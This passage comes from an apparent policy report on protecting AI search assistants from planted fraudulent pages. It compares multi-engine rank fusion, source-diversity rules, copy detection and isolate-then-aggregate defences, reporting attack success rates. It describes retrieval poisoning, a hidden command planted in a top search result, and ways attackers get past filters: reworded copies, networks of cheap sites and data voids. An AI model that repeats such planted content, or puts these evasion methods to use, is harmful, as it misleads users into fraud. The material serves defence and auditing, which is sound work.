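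The easiest gap to close may be the lack of notice about known manipulation. Web IQ's buyers must already send Microsoft the addresses of the pages they use, so when Bing removes a fake help desk's page, Microsoft could look up which applications had used it and alert their developers. Each developer could then add a warning to the chats where the phone number still appears. Developers could also tell Microsoft when a page turns out to be fraudulent, which they currently don't have to do.

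## Retrieving from several search engines

A developer that buys results from one search engine has nothing to compare them with. If that engine leaves out the airline's contact page, another might supply it. In a multi-engine design, the assistant sends its query to several engines and merges their lists. When the results conflict, it checks further or tells the user.

### Merging the lists

Each engine scores pages on its own scale, so an assistant can't compare the scores directly, but it can compare the pages' positions. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed a formula that needs only positions:

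score of a page = sum of 1 ÷ (60 + the page's rank), over all the engines that list it

Suppose engine A ranks the fraudster's page first and omits the airline's, while engines B and C do the reverse. The airline's page then gets the higher score, but small changes in the lists can put the fraudster's page ahead.

| What the engines return | Airline's score | Fraudster's score |
|---|---|---|
| A lists only the fraudster's page, B and C only the airline's | 2/61 = 0.033 | 1/61 = 0.016 |
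| The same, except that B merely resells A's results | 1/61 = 0.016 | 2/61 = 0.033 |
| A lists only the fraudster's page, B and C rank the airline's first and the fraudster's second | 2/61 = 0.033 | 1/61 + 2/62 = 0.049 |

Cormack and colleagues added the 60 to limit the influence of a single engine with unusual rankings. It makes a tenth place worth 87% as much as a first place, so the number of lists that include a page matters much more than its position in any of them. A page that two engines rank 61st outscores a page that only one engine ranks first. This helps when a fraudster has fooled one engine, but it also lets a fraudster succeed with mediocre positions in every engine. In the last row of the table, two of the three engines prefer the airline's page, but the fake page wins because it appears in three lists and the real one in two.

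Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rank aggregation methods for the Web*, had already explained that no method that scores pages by position can guarantee an order that agrees with most engines. They propose going through the merged list and moving a page up past its neighbour whenever most of the engines that rank both place it higher. In the last row of the table, this would put the airline's page first. The remedy works only if the spam page has fooled fewer than half of the engines, and Dwork and colleagues conclude that no way of combining the lists can defeat a page that has fooled most of them.

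The evidence that merging improves search comes mostly from settings without fraudsters. Cormack and colleagues merged rankings that research groups had submitted to TREC, a series of competitions in which every system searches the same documents. Their formula beat the best single system by 4% to 5% on average. It lost in one of the four competitions, where the best entry had human help and scored 0.352 against 0.283 for the merged list. So if one engine is much better than the others, merging can give worse results than using that engine alone.

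### Why the engines must fail independently

Suppose fraudsters fool each of three engines on 10% of queries, and the engines fail independently. Exactly two engines fail on 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of queries, and all three fail on 0.1%. A majority therefore fails on 2.8%, less than a third of the rate for one engine. If the three engines always fail together, the majority fails on 10%, and paying for the two extra engines doesn't reduce the developer's failure rate.

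One reseller removes the whole benefit. If B resells A's results, A and B form a majority whenever A fails, so the failure rate is 10% again.

Real engines probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each engine fails on 10% of queries, with 3 percentage points coming from campaigns that fool all three engines at once and the rest from independent failures. The majority then fails on about 4.4% of queries, and adding more engines cannot bring the rate below 3%.

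These figures assume that the assistant follows the majority. If it gives the model every result instead, the chance that at least one engine supplies the fake page rises from 10% to 27%. The model is also more likely to see the airline's page, but it has to choose correctly between the two. Moving the fake page down the merged list may not help much, since Chen and colleagues found that a planted page's position hardly affected whether a model endorsed it. The assistant needs to drop the lowest-ranked results, or treat a claim that only one engine supports as unconfirmed.

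A stricter rule is to give the phone number only if all three engines support it. Under the same assumptions, the assistant would repeat the fraudster's number on 0.1% of queries and warn the user or decline to answer on 27%. Warning or declining that often seems reasonable for a refund number but would be annoying for a restaurant recommendation.

### How much the engines' results overlap

Search engines have long returned very different pages. Search Engine Land's *Dogpile* (2007) reports two studies for Dogpile, a site that merges other engines' results. In 2005, 84.9% of the results from Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Ask appeared on only one of the four. Just over 1% of first-page results were the same across the engines, and by 2007 that share had fallen to 0.6%. Dogpile's owner, InfoSpace, had an interest in showing that people need more than one engine, and an InfoSpace manager co-wrote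 the academic version, *A study of results overlap and uniqueness among major Web search engines* (Spink, Jansen and colleagues, 2006).

Recent measurements also show little overlap among the search services that supply AI systems. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) used 150 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Every two days, starting in September 2026, they queried four services: Serper, which returns Google's results, Tavily, Parallel and Exa. Only about one in five web addresses appeared in more than one service's results. On average, each service supplied about 40 addresses per question and date, and the four together supplied 133 different ones.

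Low overlap causes two problems for the design. First, if three engines return entirely different pages, each engine's first result scores 1/61, so the fake help desk ties for first place in the merged list. Dwork and colleagues accepted that no method can do much when the lists have nothing in common. Second, if the assistant warned users whenever the engines returned different pages, it would warn them about almost every question. To give useful warnings, the assistant has to compare the claims in the pages. Different pages that give the same phone number are no cause for concern, but different phone numbers should prompt a check.

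Low overlap in sources doesn't show that engines fail independently, either. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found that Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results shared 18% of their sources on average. Both use Google's core ranking systems, so a fraudster who fools those systems could reach users through either, even if the two link to different pages.

Independence may also be weakest where the passenger needs it most. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that the websites AI answer engines cite overlap little with Google's top ten, but that on niche subjects the AI engines converged on the same few review sites and discussion threads. A fraudster who plants a phone number in one of those threads could reach several assistants at once.

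A developer can test whether search engines fail independently by running 1,000 questions with known answers through each and recording when it ranks a fraudulent page first. Two engines that each fail on 100 questions would share about 10 failures if they failed independently. If they share 60, the developer should count the pair as little more than one engine.

### Changing the engine and keeping the model

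Several researchers have given one model results from different search engines. Their experiments show how much the choice of engine matters and how often a second engine finds what the first missed, although their questions did not involve planted pages.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, had GPT-5.4 answer 100 difficult questions using Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl in turn. The model answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl, but the questions it got right differed between services. It answered 44 correctly with at least one service and only 10 with all three.

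Selvam and Ghosh describe the 44 as a ceiling because an assistant doesn't know which of its three answers is correct. A rule that accepts only answers supported by two engines would have got 22 right, fewer than any engine alone. So a majority rule that protects the passenger from a fraudster can also discard correct answers that only one engine found.

The results also suggest that the failures were linked. If the model's successes with the three services had been independent, it would have answered about 58 questions with at least one service and about 2 with all three. Some of the link must come from the questions, since some are hard with any engine. Selvam and Ghosh also ran each service only once, so some of the differences between services may be chance variation that would also appear across three runs of one service.

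Merging results does not ensure that the model uses them well. With each service, GPT-5.4 answered more than half of the questions wrongly even though the correct answer's text appeared somewhere in what it had read. For between 21% and 28% of questions, at least one search result contradicted the correct answer. Conflicting sources are therefore common even without fraud, and a warning that appeared for every conflict would soon stop being useful.

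Tao and colleagues measured how well models forecast events from stored search results. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score ranged from 0.212 with Parallel's results to 0.255 with Serper's. That 0.043 gap was larger than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of four models that used the same results.

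Most of the gap came from Serper, but this does not show that Google's ranking is poor. Tavily and Parallel return page content or excerpts chosen for the query, which probably gave the model more information because the researchers did not fetch full pages. When the models did much worse than the betting market, the most common cause was a public fact missing from their search results, often one that another service had returned. Tao and colleagues suggest that combining results from several services may help, but did not test this.

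A developer could instead pick the best engine for each question, which would cost less than querying them all. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests this is difficult. On 200 general-knowledge questions, Tavily did best most often, but Brave and DuckDuckGo each did best on many others, and the type of question did not predict which engine that would be.

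*Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared the citations of models from five AI companies. Differences between companies explained more than 96% of the variation in two of its three quality measures. Larger and smaller models that shared a search system differed only slightly. The companies' training methods also differ, so search may not be the cause.

Chen and colleagues found that the choice of model matters a lot when every model is given the same planted pages. These experiments suggest that the choice of search system can matter just as much when nobody has planted anything. Developers make both choices, so they should be able to justify both after a fraud.

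### No direct test against manipulated pages

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an assistant that searches several engines repeats fewer manipulated pages. Chen and colleagues used only Google's results, and Guerra's team studied each assistant separately. The argument that merging results protects against fraud therefore depends on the arithmetic and on the assumption that engines fail at least partly independently.

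A good test would give one model the results from each of three search engines separately, then the merged list, and count how often the model gives out the fraudster's number. It would also need to vary how many engines return the fake page, because the benefit of merging should disappear once most of them do. Tao and colleagues' method would suit this test because they store what each service returned and replay it, so every model gets the same evidence.

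### Costs and failures

Tao and colleagues list prices of $1 per 1,000 requests for Serper, $5 for Parallel, $15 for Exa and $16 for Tavily. Sending one query to all four costs 3.7 cents, so a question that needs four queries costs about 15 cents. The model also has to read about three times as much text. A developer might therefore search several engines only when the answer involves money or health.

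Searching the engines at the same time keeps the delay short, but the assistant still has to wait for the slowest one. Rudzki notes that Microsoft advertises response times under 165 milliseconds for 95% of Web IQ requests. If three engines are each independently slow on 5% of requests, about 14% of questions will wait for at least one slow reply. The developer can set a time limit, but if one engine misses it and the other two disagree, there is no majority to settle the conflict.

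Contracts also restrict combining results from different search engines. Web IQ's terms allow it when a model writes the answer, but Google's grounding service supplies no ranked list to merge. A developer that wants to include Google's ranking may therefore turn to a company that scrapes it, and risk receiving altered results.

There are also few independent engines to buy from. Dwork and colleagues counted at least 24 general-purpose search engines in February 2001. Today Google, Microsoft and Brave have their own large indexes, and Exa searches its own, but many other services pass on another engine's results. ChatGPT has many suppliers, but several of them return results that originate with Google. A developer that counts suppliers instead of indexes may think a majority of engines agree when three suppliers are returning results from the same one.

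Adding a weak engine can cancel the gain. If fraudsters fool A and B independently on 10% of queries and C on 50%, a majority vote fails on 10%, no better than A alone. If they fool C more often, the developer would do better using A alone. Dwork and colleagues gave every ranking equal weight but noted that this is easy to change, so a developer could give a weaker engine less weight. It would need to know how much spam each engine lets through, and search providers don't publish comparable figures.

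The most serious failure is manipulation that reaches every engine at once. Guerra and colleagues imagine a seller who invents a supplement called Ulvexa and urges parents on a forum to look it up. Because of this data void, where no other pages about Ulvexa exist, every engine returns the seller's. An assistant that treats agreement between engines as confirmation would recommend the supplement with more confidence than if it had searched only one. Breaking news creates similar data voids. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims about left-wing groups were online before any official account, and search engines tend to favour recent pages.

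Merging results probably helps most against new fraudulent sites, because Guerra and colleagues' results suggest that engines find and trust new sites at different speeds. It probably helps least against fraudulent posts on widely trusted government and university sites, like those in the Dark Sourcery campaign. A fraudster could also get a different fake page with the same phone number into each engine's results. The merged list would treat these as separate pages, but an assistant that compares phone numbers would see the same number from three engines. Limiting how much any one owner's pages count would address this only if the assistant can tell who owns them.

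### Recording where each passage came from

Merging makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a wrong answer. The model reads a combined list ordered by the developer's formula, not by any search provider. If the fake help desk came first on engine A and ninth on engine B, the merging software normally keeps only one copy. Without a record of both sources, A and B can each blame the other, and the developer can't show which is right.

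A developer can prevent this by attaching an origin record to every passage. The record should list each engine that returned the page, the query, the page's rank in that engine's results, the time, and whether the results were licensed or scraped. This seems technically feasible, since Tao and colleagues store the source, query and time of every result, and OpenAI's servers briefly labelled which channel supplied results in ChatGPT's data.

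The developer has to make the record when the assistant searches, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. When Tao and colleagues collected results for each question a second time, usually two days after the first, 71% of the web addresses were new. They also repeated searches for 60 questions after the events had happened, using the services' own filters to exclude later pages. Depending on the service, the filtered results practically revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, compared with 10% for results saved at the time. An investigator who searches again with a date filter may therefore find pages that the passenger's assistant never received.

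If a contract bans storing passages, as Web IQ's does, a developer could keep the address, rank and time, plus a hash. A hash is a short code computed from the text, which can later be used to check whether a saved copy of the page matches. Ideally, contracts would explicitly allow these records.

With these records, a multi-engine search provides evidence that a single search can't. If engine A put the fake help desk first while B and C put the airline's page first for the same query at the same moment, A's operator can hardly argue that no search engine could have done better. The developer would also have trouble defending itself, because its assistant had already retrieved the airline's real number when it gave the passenger the fraudster's.

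## Requiring several independent sources

Searching several engines brings in more pages, but if a fraudster has put the same fake number on seven sites, that number may appear in every engine's results. Unlike rank fusion, which counts how many engines list a page, a source diversity rule checks how many independent sources support a claim. It limits what the model may rely on, whichever engine found the page.

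### The rule step by step

Suppose the passenger's question returns ten pages. Seven belong to one network of fake help desks, and the other three are the airline's site, a newspaper and a consumer advice site. Before the assistant answers, the developer's software would:

1. group the pages by owner, using signs such as domain registration records, shared advertising accounts and matching contact details;
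2. look for pages that copy one another, and merge their groups;
3. cap each group's share of the text the model reads, for example at one page;
4. let the model state a claim as fact only if a minimum number of groups support it, for example two;
5. otherwise have the assistant qualify the claim ("only one site gives this number") or decline to answer.

The cap matters because extra pages that agree with a false claim can make a model more likely to endorse it, as Chen and colleagues found. The minimum covers the case where the only page the search found is a bad one.

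Counting sources by site owner does not work for sites where anyone can post. The Dark Sourcery posts, for example, had many hosts but one author. The software should not count posts on these sites towards the minimum number of sources, but the model could still read them, which would keep the practical advice that forums offer.

### Measuring diversity

The effective number of sources is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each group. Economists use the same sum to measure how concentrated a market is. In the passenger's results, the network has a share of 0.7 and each of the other three has 0.1:

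0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52, and 1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9

So the ten pages count as about two sources. If the software keeps one page per group, the four groups have equal shares and the effective number of sources rises to 4.

A developer should calculate this for each claim as well as for the results as a whole. If only the network's pages give a phone number, that number has one source, even though the ten results together score 1.9. The measure also depends on grouping related sites correctly. Software that misses the links between the seven fake sites will report ten sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines return a more diverse set of domains than traditional ones, but one owner can have several domains, so this doesn't establish how independent their sources are.

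Some pages with a common origin are only partly dependent. Two newspapers may print the same agency story, and one of them may also have phoned the airline. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, examines a formula for discounting such groups. If *m* pages share an origin and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth

m ÷ (1 + ρ(m − 1)) sources

Seven pages with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.75 sources, and adding more pages cannot raise the count above 2. With a correlation of 1, the seven pages count as one source. A correlation of 1 is right for the fake help desks because every page repeats the same invented phone number.

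### Detecting copies

Copying is common even among honest publishers. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a copy detector on 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-identical article at another outlet. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 came from the same news agency story, 40 from newspapers with the same owner, 22 from other syndicated material and eight from the same press release. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. A rule that counted outlets would treat most of these pairs as two sources.

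The detector, which compares short runs of words, caught 92% of reprints that had lost their first line, their agency credit and the last 30% of their text. When Metales and colleagues had language models reword the articles, it caught none. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) reports a similar result for planted pages, with a word-overlap filter catching every group of near-identical pages but no group whose author had varied the wording.

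Metales and colleagues had more success by comparing content. A rewrite usually keeps the original's names, dates and figures, while a reporter who gathers information separately tends to add new ones. Their second test flags an article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new. It caught 91% of the rewrites from one model and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When they told the model to add invented details, the test caught 74%. It recognised only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had each written their own version of the same source material.

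This test would suit news better than phone numbers. The airline's contact page and an airport's page about the airline may both contain little more than the airline's name and the same correct number. The software could merge them as copies, even if the airport had checked the number itself. Bara proves that no method using only the text of reports can reliably tell copying from independent confirmation, because identical reports can come from separate observations and very different ones from a single source. In his experiment, changing how reports presented their evidence altered the number of groups a similarity filter found by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of real origins altered it by only 0.04.

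The software therefore needs evidence from outside the text, such as ownership records, publication times and links between pages. It can also look for shared mistakes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes older research that detects copying between websites from the false values they have in common. Two sites that give the same correct number for an airline may have checked it separately, but two that give the same wrong numbers for six airlines almost certainly have a common source.

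Search providers hold much more of this evidence than developers, including the dates when pages first appeared. According to Çetin and colleagues, Bing's use of language models in its own ranking cut duplicates by 76% and low-authority content by 35%. A search provider could attach a group label to each result it sells, and the developer would then only need to count the groups.

### Why the model should not do the counting

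The models Metales and colleagues tested were bad at ignoring copies, so giving a model every page and telling it to ignore them, though simpler, may not work. The researchers showed four models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, so copies could raise its rate by at most 7 points.

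Adding a note that the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when given the note, including true ones, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of independent sources. These are small or older models, and newer ones may do better. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for the same weakness in medicine, where a model may count a second report of the same clinical trial as independent support.

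Models are also poor judges of their own answers. Chen and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1. When a planted page had misled the models, they rated their answers 0.31 higher than an outside reviewer did.

Removing copies before the model reads the evidence worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, ran both detectors and showed the model one article from each group. Without this step, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. Phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama accepted 10 points fewer, so a developer would have to measure this loss on its own model.

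### Answering from each source separately

Even with copies removed, one persuasive page can dominate an answer when the model reads all the pages together. Isolate-then-aggregate defences have the model answer the question from each page alone and then combine the answers. With a majority vote over five pages, this method returns the real number if two pages give the fake one, but fails if three do.

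*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first well-known version of this approach. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.) A simple vote fails when answers express the same fact in different words, so one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough and has the model write a final answer from them. This method suits phone numbers well because the digits are the same in every answer.

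Xiang and colleagues put one malicious page among ten Google results. Attack success rates, which had reached 90% or more against an undefended model, fell to 15% or less with the defense. On questions about recent news with no attack, the small model Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly with the keyword version of the defense and 69% without it. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote on one page. This guarantee no longer holds once half the pages are malicious. The defense did worse on longer answers. Even with no attack, it lowered Mistral's score for writing biographies from 78 to 65 out of 100.

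In *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), Shen, Imana and colleagues tried to reduce that loss. Their software also gets one answer per page, but then uses a second model to find answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of pages with no contradictions and gives those pages, in full, to the model. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten pages, under an attack that hid a command to the model in the top result.

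| | News questions, no attack | News questions, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 81 | 66 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 61 | 60 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 80 | 78 |

ReliabilityRAG lowers accuracy by about one point when nobody is attacking, compared with six to 20 points for RobustRAG. Its weakness is that it relies on search rank, and the passenger's problem began with a fake page that ranked first. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent decades making their top results hard to manipulate, which is true on average. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on news questions was 76% when the malicious page came last and 70% when it came first.

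The newest of these defences is PRA-RAG, by Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026). It represents each possible set of three pages as a list of numbers, finds the sets that cluster together and gives the model a weighted average of one central set. On one collection of general questions, the attack's success rate fell from about 45% to 1% with two small models. Accuracy on clean data fell by one point with Mistral-7B and from 67% to 53% with Vicuna-7B. PRA-RAG took about six seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG on the same equipment.

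The method's guarantee is narrower than the results suggest, because it holds only when more than half of the possible sets of pages contain no malicious page. Eight pages make 56 sets of three. One malicious page leaves 35 clean sets, but two leave only 20, which is too few. Averaging several pages also seems a bad way to reproduce an exact phone number, and it would be hard to tell a user or a court which page the number came from.

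Isolation did less well in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), where a model answered from each passage separately and took a majority vote. Attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time with five passages and 31.4% with ten, down from 57.5% without the defence. Adding two more defences lowered the rate to 21.3%, but answers took 11 times as long.

The passenger's main difficulty is that most pages about an airline don't give its refund number. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both discard pages from which the model answers "I don't know". If only three of ten pages give a number and two of those are fake, the fraudster wins the vote with a fifth of the pages. All three methods also count pages rather than owners, so a developer should first group the pages by owner and give each owner one vote. If the two fake pages belong to the same network, the vote is then a tie, and the assistant has good reason to check further.

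Isolation also doesn't suit questions that need facts from several pages. Whether the passenger is due a refund may depend on the airline's policy on one page and the reason for the cancellation on another. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and voting on each.

### Too few sources, or too many fake ones

In a data void, requiring several independent sources can stop an assistant from presenting one page as established fact, though it cannot supply the truth. It also blocks true claims that have only one source. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which a system accepted a claim once two apparently separate groups had reported it. When a fifth of the true claims had only one source, the system accepted 80% of the true claims. When four-fifths had only one, it accepted 22%. Most local and specialist facts, such as a village clinic's opening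 hours, have only one source. When an assistant finds only one source, qualifying the answer is therefore usually better than declining, since the user still gets the information and learns where it came from.

Networks of cheap sites are a harder problem because they can fill a data void with pages that appear to agree. In the same simulation, the two-group rule accepted 57% of false claims that an attacker had copied ten times. The detector misses 8% of copies, and each missed copy looks like a second source. The chance of at least one miss in ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, so attackers gain by publishing more copies. When the attacker reworded the copies, or two sites agreed on a lie without copying each other, the rule accepted every false claim.

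Raising the minimum from two sources to five would not help much, since Liu and colleagues found that 13 posts cost $14. Making each source expensive to fake would be more effective. Search engines already seem to favour older domains, and a diversity rule could go further by counting only sites with several years of unrelated content. A fraudster can still buy an old domain, but buying five with different owners and histories costs more than writing five pages. The Pravda network, with about 150 sites, shows that a state can afford this, so the rule probably protects better against fraudsters than against propagandists.

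### False balance

A badly designed rule can confuse diversity of sources with diversity of opinion. Suppose someone asks whether a vaccine causes a disease. Twenty health agencies and hospitals say no, and many of their pages cite the same large review. Software that merges pages with a common origin might count those pages as one source. A single site that says yes would also count as one, so the assistant might report that sources disagree.

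The software should count the evidence behind a claim as well as the pages that repeat it. A review that combines 30 separate studies is one document, but it draws on many observations. The rule also shouldn't require the assistant to mention every position in the search results. A dissenting claim has to meet the same minimum as any other, and one site does not meet it. If several sites do make the claim, the count only shows that it didn't come from one place, but the assistant can compare the quality of the evidence on each side and say which is stronger.

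### When one source should decide

An airline decides its own phone number, so agreement from other sources doesn't make the number more correct. If the airline's site gives one number and five travel sites give another, the airline's number is right, and the travel sites may be honest but out of date. A rule requiring at least two sources would suppress the right number, and a majority vote would replace it with the wrong one.

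The rule therefore needs an exception for facts an organisation decides for itself, such as its contact details, prices, opening hours and policies. For these, the organisation's own site should outrank any number of others. The exception should not cover claims in which the organisation has an interest. For example, the airline's site is the authority on how to request a refund, but not on whether the airline pays refunds promptly.

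The difficulty is then identifying the official site, which is what a fake help desk imitates. A diversity rule is useful again here, because regulators, airports and encyclopedias usually link to an airline's real domain, and a fraudster would find it hard to change all of those links. The assistant could use several independent sources to establish which site belongs to the airline, then take the phone number from that site alone. A developer could list the official domains of airlines, banks and large shops in advance. The assistant would still have to search for small businesses, whose impostors were the ones Podqi's test found most often.

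### Allowlists, licences and ratings

Instead of counting sources, a developer can decide beforehand which ones to trust.

| Filter | What it keeps out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of approved sites | New fake sites | Posts that fraudsters place on approved sites |
| Licensed publishers | Anonymous pages | Press releases and errors that the publishers carry |
| Reliability ratings | Sites with a poor record | Unrated sites, unless the developer excludes them |

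Allowlists work best for assistants with narrow tasks, such as an airline's own chatbot. For a general assistant, an allowlist broad enough to be useful would include university and news sites. The Dark Sourcery posts appeared on university sites, and the $80 press release for *Get Found* appeared on news sites.

Licensing gives the developer a known supplier and perhaps permission to store the text, which would help with tracing, but it is weak evidence that the text is accurate. It also gives the developer a commercial reason to favour the publishers it has paid, and a user who sees ten licensed titles may not know that two companies own them all.

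Ratings are more flexible because they can change a source's weight without excluding it. But they are coarse. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias*, 51% of the ratings were only a category, with no full score. A rating of a whole site also can't distinguish its journalism from its paid announcements.

The main objection to all three is that they entrench large outlets. A new local newspaper starts with no rating, no licence and no place on a list, and without citations from assistants it gets fewer readers and has less chance of earning any of these. Çetin and colleagues warn that AI search may concentrate the information economy further, and a shared list of trusted publishers would add to that concentration. It would also reduce the number of independent sources that the diversity rule depends on.

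The objection is strong against using these filters to decide who may appear at all, but weaker against using them only to decide when a claim needs more support. An assistant could quote the unrated newspaper by name about a council meeting, but require a second source before repeating its advice on a medicine dose.

Another possibility is to judge individual pages. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to score each page for persuasive techniques such as stacked endorsements and attacks on named rivals. It moves suspicious pages to the bottom and records the reason so that the owner can appeal. It flagged 1.2% of honest texts and caught 90% and 96% of two kinds of attack, mostly on Amazon listings, but only 50% and 77% on passages from the web. It also misses pages that don't argue, such as a fake contact page with just a logo and a phone number.

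### What a regulator could require and audit

A law that required three sources for every answer would be easy to write but also easy to game. It would also stop an assistant from giving an airline's phone number based only on the airline's own website. A regulator would do better to require developers to have a source diversity rule for risky subjects, publish how it works and test the results. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest search services to assess risks to media pluralism, which could justify asking how many different owners control the sources used in their answers.

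The published description should explain how the developer groups sites, how many groups must support a claim on each kind of subject, and when one authority is enough. It should also state the grounds for excluding a site and how the site's owner can appeal. The developer can share the detailed detection signals only with the auditor, because publishing them would help fraudsters.

The auditor could then run the assistant on stored search results with known answers, adding one, two, three or more fake pages, sometimes from one owner and sometimes from several. Plotting the results would show how many independent fakes it takes to change the answer. Xiang and colleagues' certified accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of questions on which no single page could make the answer wrong. The auditor should also include true claims with only one source and count how often the assistant refuses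 to repeat them, because a developer could otherwise pass the test with an assistant that declines to answer nearly everything.

An auditor can check whether an answer depends on one owner by removing each owner's pages in turn, asking the question again, and seeing whether the answer changes. Counting citations would not be enough, since an assistant can link to pages from five owners and take its answer from one.
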